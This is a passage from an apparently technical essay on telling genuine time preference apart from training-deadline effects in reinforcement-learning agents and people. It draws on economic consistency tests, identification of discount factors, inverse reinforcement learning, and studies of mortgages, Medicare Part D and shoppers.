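With γ = 1, the agent switches to the reward of 3 once training episodes last at least eight steps, but with γ = 0.7 it never switches. Retraining with longer episodes, while keeping γ and everything else the same, can therefore show whether a habit comes from short episodes or from the discount factor in the objective.

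If the six-step limit was only a truncation, the experimenter can correct the training code without lengthening the episodes, using partial-episode bootstrapping to restore the value of rewards beyond the limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* instead runs episodes past their nominal limit, which would need only five extra steps here because no reward lies further away. Correcting the code is the cleaner test, since longer episodes also change which situations the agent sees and how often. But that correction isn't an option when the deadline is a real part of the task.

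Longer episodes can make learning harder. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, agents trained with up to 20 steps learned much more slowly than the one limited to five, partly because it was harder to work out which steps had led to the reward. An agent that still takes the small coin after retraining may not have learned what lies at the end of the corridor. The experimenter can check by removing the small coin and seeing whether the agent then goes for the large one.

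An agent that persists longer after retraining is also not necessarily more patient. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared language models that work through a computer's command line, with training horizons labelled from 4K to 16K. The 4K model gave up too early, and the 16K model often carried on too long. On one task, the 8K model succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13.0 rounds per run on average, while the 16K model succeeded in three of eight and took 23.1. In its failed runs on another task, the 16K model often wrote a working script and then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem.

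Continuing to work on a finished script brings no later reward, so these runs are not evidence for a higher δ. Retraining changed how long the models kept working, but a test of patience would have to show that they continued when waiting increased their reward and stopped when it did not.

### What a deadline does to consistent choice

Economists have a set of tests for choices over time that also helps to identify a deadline. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that people often run together:

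- **Stationarity** concerns choices made on a single date. Moving both rewards further into the future by the same amount doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- **Time invariance** concerns the same delays on different dates. Someone who would wait a week for an extra $5 today would also do so next month.
- **Time consistency** concerns the same two dated rewards. The person ranks them the same way in advance as when the earlier one comes due.

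Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. For example, suppose a person's choices are stationary and time invariant, and the person prefers $105 in five weeks to $100 in four. By stationarity, they also prefer $105 in a week to $100 today. By time invariance, they will still have that preference in four weeks, when the original $100 is due and the $105 is a week away, so their choice between the original payments will not change, as time consistency requires.

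A known deadline breaks stationarity and time invariance but not time consistency. Suppose the clock reader is in a ten-step episode, with steps numbered from 0 to 9. On step 0, it chooses 3 units on step 5 over 1 unit immediately. Also on step 0, it chooses 1 unit on step 6 over 3 units on step 11, because the episode ends before step 11. Moving both rewards six steps later reverses its choice, so its choices are not stationary. When step 6 arrives, it takes the 1 unit as planned, so its choices are time consistent. But it now turns down a five-step wait that it accepted on step 0, so they are not time invariant.

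| Agent | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter, no deadline | yes | yes | yes |
| No discounting, known deadline | no | no | yes |
| Hyperbolic discounter, no deadline | no | yes | no |
| No clock, trained on full returns | no | yes | no |

The philosopher Schwarz makes a related point with a preference about having wine on day 10. This preference isn't stationary, because it is tied to one day, but the person's present and future selves agree about it. So a non-stationary preference doesn't by itself show a lapse in self-control.

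Halevy measured all three properties in first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. On the first day, the students chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. They also chose between $100 in four weeks and the same amounts a week after that. Four weeks later, they repeated the first set of choices. Each set gave the amount at which a student switched to the later payment. A student's choices were stationary if this amount was the same in the first and second sets, time invariant if it was the same in the first and third, and time consistent if it was the same in the second and third.

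Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent. Of those, 15 were not stationary, so they showed the pattern that a deadline produces. Seven of the 15 were less willing to wait when the payments were further off. Halevy suggests that a student might expect to be more likely to miss a tutorial, and so a payment, as the end of term approaches. A student who turns out to be right about this has no reason to change the earlier choice. In a repeat with 59 students, only three were time consistent but not stationary.

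The same three lists would work for an agent, with steps in place of weeks. Halevy did not let the students see their earlier answers when they chose again, because people may repeat an answer just to appear consistent. A language model's earlier answers normally stay in its input, so the experimenter should remove them before repeating the question.

The lists can mislead if the agent learns about the deadline between them, because it would then change its earlier choice and look time inconsistent when only its information had changed. They also fail to identify the short-trained agent, whose choices depend only on delay. It would wait one step for 1.3 units instead of taking 1 now, since 1.3 × 5/6 ≈ 1.08. If both rewards are four steps further away, it prefers the sooner one, because 1 × 2/6 is more than 1.3 × 1/6. Four steps later it would switch to the later reward, as an agent with a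 genuine but non-exponential time preference might.

Trying several delays distinguishes the short-trained agent from the discounter with a δ of 0.7, which would refuse to wait even one step for 1.3 units. But another discounter could have exactly the same weights as the short-trained agent. If an agent without a clock learns by one-step bootstrapping in five-step episodes, its weights match those of an exponential discounter with a δ of 0.8, and changing the delays will not distinguish them.

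### Whether a habit from training deadlines is a time preference

The short-trained agent was trained with a discount factor γ of 1, so its objective did not penalize waiting. It puts a low value on the reward of 3 only because of a training time limit that no longer applies. Yet it takes the reward of 1 at every test deadline, whatever the clock shows. Whether this counts as a time preference is disputed.

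The argument that the short-trained agent has a time preference is based on its behaviour. The agent gives later rewards less weight regardless of how many steps remain, so its behaviour doesn't meet the definition of a deadline effect. Halevy, like many economists, treats preferences as whatever accounts for a person's choices, regardless of the thinking behind them. By that standard, the short-trained agent has a time preference as much as the discounter does.

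How the disposition arose also does not seem to matter. If people are impatient because their ancestors often died before a later reward arrived, they are still impatient now that they live longer. Economists have even counted errors about the future among the causes of time preference. Frederick and colleagues describe how Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in 1889, attributed it partly to a systematic tendency to underestimate future wants, much as the short-trained agent systematically underestimates future rewards.

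The argument against calling this a time preference relies on Frederick and colleagues' distinction between caring less about a reward because it is later and expecting less from it. In training, a reward five steps away arrived one time in six, so 0.50 was a correct estimate of the average value of the 3. The agent is now acting on an outdated estimate. In his passage about prodigal sailors, Rae also mentions people who spent lavishly in the West Indies but lived economically after moving to healthier parts of Europe, which he took as evidence that danger had caused their spending. The agent trained on short episodes can't detect that its environment has changed, but after retraining in 50-step episodes, with γ still at 1, it takes the 3.

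Retraining can change almost any disposition, including a real preference, as a defender of the first view can point out. But this retraining changed only the length of episodes. It gave the agent new evidence about whether later rewards arrive and left the objective's weight on delay unchanged. The same retraining does not change the behavior of an agent trained with γ = 0.7. The second argument is therefore stronger wherever someone can repeat the training and see the difference.

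Retraining may not be necessary if the agent can learn during the test, like a language model that keeps a record of earlier episodes. The experimenter could have it go down the corridor and collect the 3 in several long episodes, then offer it a free choice. An agent with an outdated forecast should start to wait, while one that dislikes delay should still take the 1. An agent with a fixed policy can't learn from these episodes, so its behaviour during the test won't distinguish the two explanations.

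## Estimating discounting from how choices change as the deadline nears

An observer can estimate an agent's discount factor δ from how its choices change near the deadline, but will misjudge δ if the model leaves the deadline out. The machines described earlier cost 1 unit and add 0.1 on every remaining step, so an agent that doesn't discount would keep buying them until 11 steps were left. If an agent instead buys its last one with 15 steps left, its δ is between about 0.947 and 0.954.

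*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* builds an estimator on the same idea. The estimator takes the rewards as known and assumes the agent values two actions equally when it switches from one to the other. It then searches for the discount curve that brings those two values closest together.

The method depends on knowing how much the agent values the rewards. If the observer doesn't know that, the same last purchase also fits an agent with a δ of 1 that values the machine's output at about 0.07 per step. Experimenters can read the reward in their own training code, but a trained agent may not value outcomes exactly as the code specifies, and a language model's prompt often contains no numerical reward.

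### Why every discount factor fits

Without further assumptions about rewards, any discount factor can explain an agent's choices perfectly when paired with some set of rewards. More data doesn't help, since this is true even if the observer knows the exact probability of every choice. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) traces this problem to work by the economists Rust in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

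For example, in a three-step task, the agent can stop on any step, which ends the task with a reward of 0, or continue, which gives a reward of −0.5. Each option also adds a random amount to the reward, drawn anew on each step. The agent sees these amounts before choosing, but the observer never does. The agent sometimes continues even when stopping would give a higher immediate reward, because the next step may bring a better draw. If the random amounts follow logit noise, the distribution economists usually assume, the agent's choices follow the Boltzmann rule described earlier.

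The observer records the log odds of continuing, which are the natural logarithm of the chance of continuing divided by the chance of stopping. An agent with a δ of 0.9 produces these figures:

| Steps left after the present one | Chance of continuing | Log odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.3% | 0.091 |
| 1 | 48.2% | −0.073 |
| 0 | 37.8% | −0.500 |

The next table gives the payoffs for continuing that would reproduce those choices under four different discount factors.

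| Assumed δ | Payoff with 2 steps left | Payoff with 1 step left | Payoff with 0 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | −0.073 | −0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.237 | −0.310 | −0.500 |
| 0.9 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 1 | −0.566 | −0.547 | −0.500 |

Every row fits the choices exactly. An observer who assumed a δ of 0 would conclude that the agent gives no weight to future rewards and that continuing becomes less rewarding as the task goes on.

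According to Abbring and Daljord, researchers usually deal with this by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, often with little economic justification. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) instead starts with prior beliefs about the rewards and the discount factor, then updates them using the agent's actions. When several explanations fit the actions equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior beliefs. The model has no deadline.

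### Using the remaining time

Only the row for 0.9 has the same payoff on every step, so an observer with good reason to think the payoff didn't change can rule out the other three.

Estimating discounting from a deadline requires assuming that the number of steps left changes future payoffs but not the present payoff. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. Bajari, Chu, Nekipelov and Park used it in 2016 to prove that a deadline can reveal the discount factor. Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019) restate the proof in *Comments on “Identification and Semiparametric Estimation...”*.

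Write u for the unknown payoff from continuing and Vₕ for the value of reaching a step with h steps left, before the agent sees that step's random amounts. Apart from those amounts, stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth u + δVₕ₋₁. Under logit noise, the log odds Lₕ equal the difference between the two:

Lₕ = u + δVₕ₋₁

The observer can't see V directly but can work it out from the agent's later choices. Stopping always pays 0 on average, so an agent that rarely stops must expect a lot from continuing. If qₕ is the chance of stopping with h steps left, logit noise makes the relationship exact:

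Vₕ = ln(1 + e^(Lₕ)) = −ln qₕ

Now take the log odds at two different times, with h and k steps left, and subtract one from the other. The unknown payoff u is the same in both, so it cancels:

δ = (Lₕ − Lₖ) / (Vₕ₋₁ − Vₖ₋₁)

The discount factor is the change in the agent's log odds divided by the change in the value of what comes next. In the example, the log odds rise by 0.165 between one step left and two. The value of the next step rises by 0.183, from −ln 0.622 = 0.474 to −ln 0.518 = 0.657. Dividing 0.165 by 0.183 gives a discount factor of 0.9, and the observer didn't need to know that the reward for continuing was −0.5.

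The observer can also use the last step as one of the two times, but must then supply the value of what comes after it. If that value is 0, the calculation is (−0.073 + 0.500)/0.474, which again gives 0.9. If that value is unknown, the observer should leave the last step out of the comparison. The agent's choice on that step already reflects whatever it expects afterwards, so V₀ and an estimate from the two earlier steps are still correct.

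The payoff, as the agent values it, must stay constant. If a robot's battery makes each step more costly, or a designer adds a penalty for finishing late, the change in log odds reflects both changing payoffs and discounting. Stopping must also be worth the same at any time, which isn't the case if the agent can use the remaining time for something else.

### How much data the estimate needs

*A Simple and Robust Estimator for Discount Factors* (Daljord, Nekipelov and Park, 2019) turns the formula into a regression. The researcher first estimates the chance of each choice at each time and in each situation, then uses those estimates to calculate the value of the next step. The discount factor is the slope of the line that relates changes in log odds to changes in that value. The line has to pass through zero, because an agent has no reason to change its choices if nothing about the future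 has changed.

They warn that the estimate becomes unstable when the value of the next step hardly changes over time. This happens quickly if the three-step task is made longer. Moving back from the deadline, the changes in value are 0.474, 0.183, 0.083, 0.040 and 0.019, each less than half the one before.

We calculate that an observer with 10,000 independent choices from each step would estimate δ with a standard error of about 0.07 by comparing the last two steps. Comparing the two steps before the deadline step doesn't require a known end value, but the standard error would be about 0.2, which is too large to tell a δ of 0.9 from one of 0.6.

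Choice probabilities are easier to measure in trained agents, because many learned policies, including those of language models, compute a probability for each possible output. An experimenter with access to the model can read these probabilities directly and avoid sampling error. The assumptions behind the formula then matter more than the amount of data.

### Discount curves of any shape

Daljord and colleagues extend the method to agents that do not discount exponentially. Write D(1) for the weight of a reward one step away and D(2) for the weight of a reward two steps away. With two steps left, the log odds in the example become

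L₂ = u + D(1) · V₁ + [D(2) − D(1)²] · p₁ · V₀,

where p₁ is the chance that the agent continues with one step left. The last term is a correction. V₁ already includes the final step's reward, with a weight of D(1), so multiplying V₁ by D(1) gives that reward a weight of D(1)² instead of D(2). For an exponential discounter D(2) equals D(1)², and the correction disappears.

When the agent can gain nothing after the deadline, the three log odds give three equations for u, D(1) and D(2). In a longer task, the observer needs choices from every step up to the last, and the values of the different future steps must not all rise and fall together.

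The extension assumes that agents foresee their own inconsistency. The gym member described earlier does not, or it would never have bought the membership. The method infers what the agent expected to choose from what it later chose, so the method fails if the two differ.

Whether a trained agent meets this condition probably depends on how it learned. An agent that learns from full returns under its current policy values each situation by what it actually does afterward, so it behaves as if it foresaw its later choices. An agent that calculates values as if all its later choices would suit its present weights is more like the gym member.

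Even when the assumption is correct, the shape of the curve is hard to measure. A present-biased agent gives an extra penalty to any reward that isn't immediate. Suppose it multiplies every later reward by 0.8 and also discounts by 0.9 per step, so D(1) is 0.72 and D(2) is 0.648. With two steps left in the example, it continues 49.3% of the time. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.72 continues 48.6% of the time at that point and makes the same choices as the present-biased agent on the last two steps. Even with everything else known exactly, the observer would need about 20,000 runs for this difference to reach two standard errors.

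In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a 2020 manuscript that appeared online in 2025, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov show that two exclusion restrictions are usually enough, in principle, to narrow the present-bias factor and the ordinary discount factor to a finite number of pairs. In their simulations, however, the data determined the product of the two factors fairly well but left each factor uncertain. They simulated 100 data sets, each with a million agents choosing over three periods with factors of 0.80 and 0.50, and the estimates were scattered along a curve on which the two factors multiply to about 0.40.

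One way to test for present bias is to look directly for preference reversals, in which a person chooses a smaller reward now over a larger one later, but would wait for the larger one if both were further away. An experimenter can offer a trained agent those choices, as Halevy did with students, so there is little reason to infer present bias from the agent's stopping decisions.

### Agents that misjudge or ignore the clock

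The formula also assumes rational expectations, meaning that the agent's expectations match what happens on average, but a learned agent may be wrong about its deadline. The table applies the formula to several such agents in the three-step task. All have a δ of 0.9 except the one in the last row, and the final column assumes that nothing follows the deadline.

| Agent | Log odds with 2, 1 and 0 steps left | Estimate from 2 and 1 steps left | Estimate from 1 and 0 steps left |
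|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the deadline | 0.091, −0.073, −0.500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always expects two steps too many | 0.202, 0.166, 0.091 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Expects 2 more steps, then still 2, then 1 | 0.091, 0.091, −0.073 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expects twice as many steps as remain | 0.202, 0.091, −0.500 | 0.41 | 1.25 |
| Ignores the clock and acts as if the task had no end | 0.236, 0.236, 0.236 | none | 0 |
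| Knows the deadline and has a δ of 0 | −0.500, −0.500, −0.500 | none | 0 |

A constant error in the agent's count of the steps left does not distort the discounting estimate, as long as the observer leaves out the last step. If the agent always expects two steps too many, its count still falls by one each step, so its choices change as they would in a task two steps longer. Including the last step distorts the estimate because the observer enters 0 for the future there, while the agent still expects two more steps.

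When the agent revises its estimate of its deadline, the error no longer cancels. Suppose it expects two more steps, then notices one step later that it still has two. Its log odds stay the same between those steps, but the observer's calculated value for the next step changes, so the formula returns 0. A patient agent that keeps postponing its expected deadline can therefore look completely short-sighted. A language model might do this if it learns more about its budget partway through a task.

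When an agent thinks it has twice the real number of steps, its earlier steps give an estimate of 0.41, which looks believable but is badly wrong. Comparing with the last step gives 1.25. Estimates from different pairs of steps should agree if the assumptions are correct, so this disagreement is a warning that an assumption has failed, though it doesn't show which one.

An agent that ignores the clock is harder to detect. Its choices never change, so comparing the two earlier steps gives zero divided by zero. If the observer includes the last step, the formula gives zero divided by a positive number, so the estimated δ is 0 although the agent's actual δ is 0.9.

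Daljord and colleagues distinguish these cases in principle. If the value of the future shifts and the agent doesn't respond, they infer that it is myopic (δ = 0). If the value doesn't shift, the choices carry no information about time preference. An agent that ignores the clock acts on a future value that never shifts, whatever the real deadline is. But a truly myopic agent with constant payoffs also makes the same choices throughout, as the last row shows. The two agents produce identical estimates, so observers need some other change in future payoffs to tell them apart.

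### Changing the future without the clock

Exclusion restrictions can also use variables other than time. Suppose a light shows whether continuing will earn a bonus on the next step, without affecting the current reward for continuing. If the agent continues more often when the light is on, it gives some weight to the next step, even if it has no information about how many steps are left. If stopping ends the task, the discount factor is the same kind of ratio as before, with the change in the log odds of continuing divided by the change in the value of the next step.

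For an agent without a clock, the estimate would also reflect what the agent learned from the hidden deadline in training. If it learned by one-step bootstrapping and every situation had a 1 in 100 chance of being the last, an agent with a γ of 1 would appear to have a discount factor of 0.99. We can use the light to show that such an agent isn't myopic, but not to separate its time preference from a learned expectation that the task might stop.

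Economists have used similar changes outside the laboratory. Daljord and colleagues mention a study of solar panels in which subsidy programmes changed a household's future energy costs but not the upfront price of installation. Another study used expected future video games to estimate how far ahead console buyers look.

### When several discount factors fit

A stopping decision is a convenient special case because stopping has no future consequences, so its value doesn't depend on the discount factor δ. In most tasks, both options have future consequences, and the value of each depends on δ. Abbring and Daljord show that an exclusion restriction then leaves a set of possible discount factors, which may contain more than one value. The set is finite if the observer excludes values very close to 1.

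In one example with three situations and two choices, δ values of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain the same data. The same response may come from an agent that cares little about a large change in its future or from one that cares a lot about a small change. When the future itself depends on δ, an observer can't always tell which.

A deadline limits how many discount factors can fit the observed choices. If the observer compares two steps, and h steps remain after the earlier one, at most h discount factors fit. A comparison between the last two steps of an episode therefore allows at most one, while a comparison that starts 20 steps before the end could allow up to 20. However, an unknown end value distorts the estimate most in the last steps, so an observer who compares later steps to get a unique estimate has to be surer about what follows the deadline.

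The limit is often higher than the actual number of discount factors that fit. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, women decide whether to work partly because experience leads to better pay later, and only the true value of 0.80 fits. Researchers can also add more exclusion restrictions, because the true discount factor has to satisfy all of them. If no value satisfies them all, researchers can reject the model, which they can't do when the rewards are unrestricted.

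### Recovering the rewards instead

A deadline can also help an observer who already knows the discount factor to infer the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and show that, without a deadline, one agent's choice probabilities do not constrain its value function at all. The observer can pick any value for each situation and find rewards that fit both those values and the observed choice probabilities.

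A known end removes much of that freedom. If the observer knows what the agent gains at the end, the agent's choices on the last step show how its immediate rewards compare. If the rewards stay the same throughout the episode, they must also explain its earlier choices. Cao and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the rewards, apart from an added constant, if the agent can reach every situation and its actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

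The episode can be as short as one step more than the agent needs to reach the most distant state, if actions are deterministic and the agent can stay in its starting state. On a five-by-five grid, for example, an agent that starts in a corner and can stand still needs eight moves to reach the opposite corner, so nine steps are enough.

An observer can sometimes detect that an assumed discount factor is wrong. In the three-step task, an observer who assumed a δ of 0.5 would find no constant payoff that fits. But the theorem applies only when the observer knows the discount factor and the end value, so it doesn't guarantee that every wrong assumption can be detected this way. Cao and colleagues also point out that many methods for inferring rewards implicitly treat the agent as myopic, because they link the probability of an action directly to its immediate reward. These methods therefore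 can't be used to test whether an agent is short-sighted.

### Borrowers, patients and shoppers

Daljord and colleagues applied their estimator to American subprime mortgages, using the data from the 2016 study. They followed 11,685 fixed-rate loans with 30-year terms, taken out between January 2000 and September 2007, until March 2013 at the latest. Each month a borrower could default, repay the whole loan early, or make the normal payment. The researchers assumed that the immediate payoff of each choice did not depend on the loan's age once they had accounted for factors such as the interest rate, the value of the house and the amount still owed.

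The estimated discount factor was 0.982 per month, or about 0.80 per year, with a standard error of 0.017 on the monthly figure. The 95% interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.02 per month, so the data are consistent with borrowers who discount heavily or not at all. Two other methods, which estimated the payoffs together with the discount factor, gave 0.974 and 0.972.

The study is also a weak test of how people behave near a deadline, because every loan still had more than 16 years to run. At a discount factor of 0.982, a payment 200 months away gets less than 3% weight, so the approach of the final payment should barely affect a borrower's decision. Daljord and colleagues checked that the value of the future varied enough for their calculation, but some of the change in defaults could have another cause. For example, default-prone borrowers leave the data early, so those who remain would default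 less often even if nobody's view of the future had changed.

Medicare Part D, the US federal programme that covers prescription drugs for older people, has a deadline every year. Abbring and Daljord describe a 2015 study of it by Finkelstein and colleagues. In that study's data, patients paid 25% of the cost of further drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. A myopic patient would cut back only after reaching $2,510, while a patient who looked ahead would cut back earlier if that threshold was close. How much earlier depends partly on how much of the year is left.

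If a prescription is worth the same to a patient at two levels of spending below $2,510, the difference in purchases between those levels reflects the expected future price. Abbring and Daljord's result implies that this comparison narrows the discount factor to a set of values, which may contain more than one. The comparison also assumes that patients know how close they are to the threshold, and a patient who never checks would look myopic.

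The same doubt applies to a study of margarine purchases that Abbring and colleagues mention. In its model, shoppers become loyal to the brand they buy, so a shopper who looks ahead should avoid getting attached to an expensive one. The estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week, which gives a reward four weeks away a weight of about 0.03. Few people discount the future that steeply. A simpler explanation is that most shoppers don't think about next month's prices when choosing margarine.

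### What a test on a trained agent would need

As far as we know, nobody has published work that applies these estimators to a trained agent. Yao and colleagues' method for several experts comes closest in machine learning, but it doesn't model a deadline.

The assumption about noise would need the most care. Logit noise affects both the agent's choices and its plans, because the agent expects to benefit from good draws later. This is exactly true of some agents trained with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus to the reward for keeping choices varied. Cao and colleagues study such agents, whose choice probabilities and values obey the same equations as in the stopping example. Soft Actor-Critic, which Sabatini and colleagues used for legged robots, trains agents on an objective of this kind.

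Other agents add randomness only when they act. A Q-learning agent, for instance, may calculate its values as if it would always take the best action, then pick actions at random with probabilities based on those values. Suppose continuing pays 0.5 instead of −0.5 and δ is again 0.9. This agent's log odds are 1.355, 0.95 and 0.5 with two, one and no steps left. The formula gives 0.405/0.303, or about 1.34, which would mean that the agent prefers to get its rewards later. If the agent always takes the best action, its log odds are infinite and the formula can't be used.

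Experimenters could avoid this problem by supplying the noise themselves. They would add a random bonus to each option on every step, show it to the agent before it chooses, and train the agent under those conditions. The bonuses wouldn't have to follow the logit form, because Abbring and Daljord's results hold for any known noise distribution that is continuous and unbounded, but the formula for V would change.

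The agent would also need enough experience of the deadline during training. In the three-step task, an agent that starts at the beginning reaches the last step in about a quarter of its runs. In a 20-step version, an agent that continued about half the time at each step would reach the last step about twice in a million runs, so it would have little chance to learn that the task ends there. Starting episodes at different points, with the correct number of steps shown, would give it practice at every distance from the deadline.
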